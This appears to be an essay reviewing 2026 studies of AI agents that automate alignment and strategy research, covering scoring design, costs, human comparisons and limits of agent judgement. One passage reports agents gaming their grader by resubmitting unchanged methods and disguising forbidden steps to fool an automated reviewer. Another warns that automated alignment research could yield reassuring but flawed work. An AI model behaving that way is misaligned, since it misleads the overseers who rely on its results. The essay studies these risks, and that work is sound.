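In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and got a score from a separate program. The agents kept trying for up to 48 hours and shared their results in a forum.

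Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five tests. For each test, they calculated how far the method had moved the model from its untrained score towards a perfect one, as a percentage of that gap. The final score was the geometric mean of these percentages. If a method closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, an ordinary average would give it 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't do well by raising the model's score on only the easiest test. The program also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

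For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each person earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, excluding the computing used for training, and one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

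The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which scored well by luck. If random variation typically moved a score by three points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about eight points better than it was. But the agents' leading methods also improved results on an unseen test for all ten problems, so luck doesn't explain the whole gain.

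They also gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs, which did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. People may not need to tell agents what to try on problems like these, though people still chose the problem and built the tests.

In an early experiment closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The score is impressive, but it covers only those ten behaviours.

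Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it disguised a forbidden step so that an automated reviewer would approve it. None of these attempts became a reported result, partly because fixed rules and a full record of the agents' work allowed the team to find and exclude them.

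### When only an expert can judge it

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task with no score to improve. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about how language models take on personas, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives has changed. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run AI models, and extra money for computing to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. One of the original researchers then reviewed the paper.

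The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing computing environments. They had begun with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human researchers first tried, but dropped the most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on its approach after five.

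The agents could also have AI systems review their drafts. These reviews found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of going back to try something else. Kirgis and colleagues note that the AI reviews may not have been as good as they look. Since both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

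Some of the failures seem easy to fix. Both agents went over the page limit and left more than half of their AI model budget unspent. Others matter more for strategy, such as poor judgement about what would count as a good answer and failure to abandon a weak approach. A repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, although that agent spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days.

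Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions their own way. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, as they acknowledge. However, the reviewers' criticisms were specific, and Kirgis and colleagues published most of the material so that others could judge it. They plan to test newer models, and the result may not hold for long.

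Before the experiments, twelve collaborators who work on AI research and policy had made predictions. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%, so the rejections weren't a surprise. But most of them underestimated the agents at engineering, the part of research that is easiest to check. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about it expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen.

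OpenAI's claims about its own systems fit the same pattern. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the company said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. They noted that OpenAI's 81-page safety report doesn't mention this contribution. Even if the saving was as large as the company said, training a model has many measurable results, so success at it is weak evidence that the same system could decide which of two policies would be safer.

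### Why strategy is a hard case

This gap may last for a while because developers improve AI systems partly by rewarding them for correct answers, which works best when a program can check the answer. In another forum comment, Ord argued that progress on tests has therefore become a poorer guide to how good AI is at work that nobody tests. If he is right, we can't use the measures that show rapid progress in coding to predict when strategy capacity will reach 100 times its present level.

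Strategy is also less suited to automation than alignment research, where people can at least run experiments. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe how an automated research programme could, even without sabotage by AI systems, produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Its developers would then be confident that their next system was aligned when it wasn't. If the programme failed to find a solution, they would at least know not to proceed.

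Such errors could be hard to see, because small changes to Carlsmith's premises are enough to halve his estimate of the risk. If an AI system had a slight tendency to reassure people, a thousand copies of it would probably share that tendency, so averaging their answers wouldn't remove it. A hundredfold increase in research capacity could then make people more confident but no better informed.

Forecasting is one part of strategy where people can eventually check the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's claim that language models can match superforecasters is still disputed. Even if it is correct, it would mostly apply to questions that resolve soon. Vaintrob and colleagues think that people can already forecast simple quantities reasonably well, but that such forecasts aren't enough to find out where to intervene.

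Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* sketches more ambitious tools. With these, anyone could get a forecast as easily as they now search the web. They could also explore the consequences of a plan through generated scenarios, or get a professional-quality political analysis from public information. A reader with experience of scenario planning objected that its main value often comes from getting the relevant people in a room to think about the future. Officials who receive four options from a computer may lose the skill of imagining other options, and people with local knowledge won't have had a chance to add their own. This is a drawback of automating research meant to inform a particular decision-maker, but it matters less for background facts that the decision-maker would never have collected personally.

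### What one researcher can take on now

These results suggest that a researcher should choose which parts of a question to give an agent based on how somebody could check the agent's work.

| Part of a strategy question | How somebody could check it | What an agent can usefully do now |
|---|---|---|
| Which states changed their liability laws, and when? | Read the laws | Most of the work |
| Will a company report a certain test score by next June? | Wait | Produce a first forecast |
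| How long would a country need to build a secret data centre? | Compare it with known projects, which only partly resemble it | Collect the cases and do the calculations |
| Would people regain control after a major AI disaster? | Nobody can check in time | Find objections to a person's answer |
| Is a dictatorship worse than a world run by misaligned AI? | There is no agreed standard | Set out the arguments |

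The first kind of task used to take up much of a project. One person doing the study of voluntary standards that Barnard wanted might have managed to collect the records for one industry. With agents to find the records, write the code and repeat the analysis under different assumptions, the same person could plausibly study five industries. With similar help, Cotra could have tried a wide range for every input to her model. Agents also make it easier for one person to follow a question into unfamiliar subjects, though they may be less able to notice mistakes there.

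But the time needed for judgement soon limits how much agents can speed up research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 70 spent collecting data, programming and running the analysis, and 30 spent choosing the question and working out what the results mean. If agents make the first part ten times faster, the project takes 37 days, so the researcher can do 2.7 times as many projects. If checking the agents' work takes another ten days, that falls to 2.1 times. Even if the agents worked instantly and never needed checking, the researcher could do only 3.3 times as many.

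This affects the cut-off in the just-in-time argument too. For the same number of people to do 100 times as much strategy research, the time they spend on a 100-day project would have to fall from 30 days to one. Faster programming and data collection can't achieve that, so AI would also have to take over nearly all of the judgement, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study handled badly.

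Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. A strategy researcher can copy some of this by writing down, before starting an agent, what evidence would change the answer and what would show that an approach had failed. For the study of voluntary standards, the researcher might decide which firms make a fair comparison and how large a fall in accidents would matter to a legislator. An agent can then do much of the work, and the researcher can accept or reject the result on grounds other than how well it is written.
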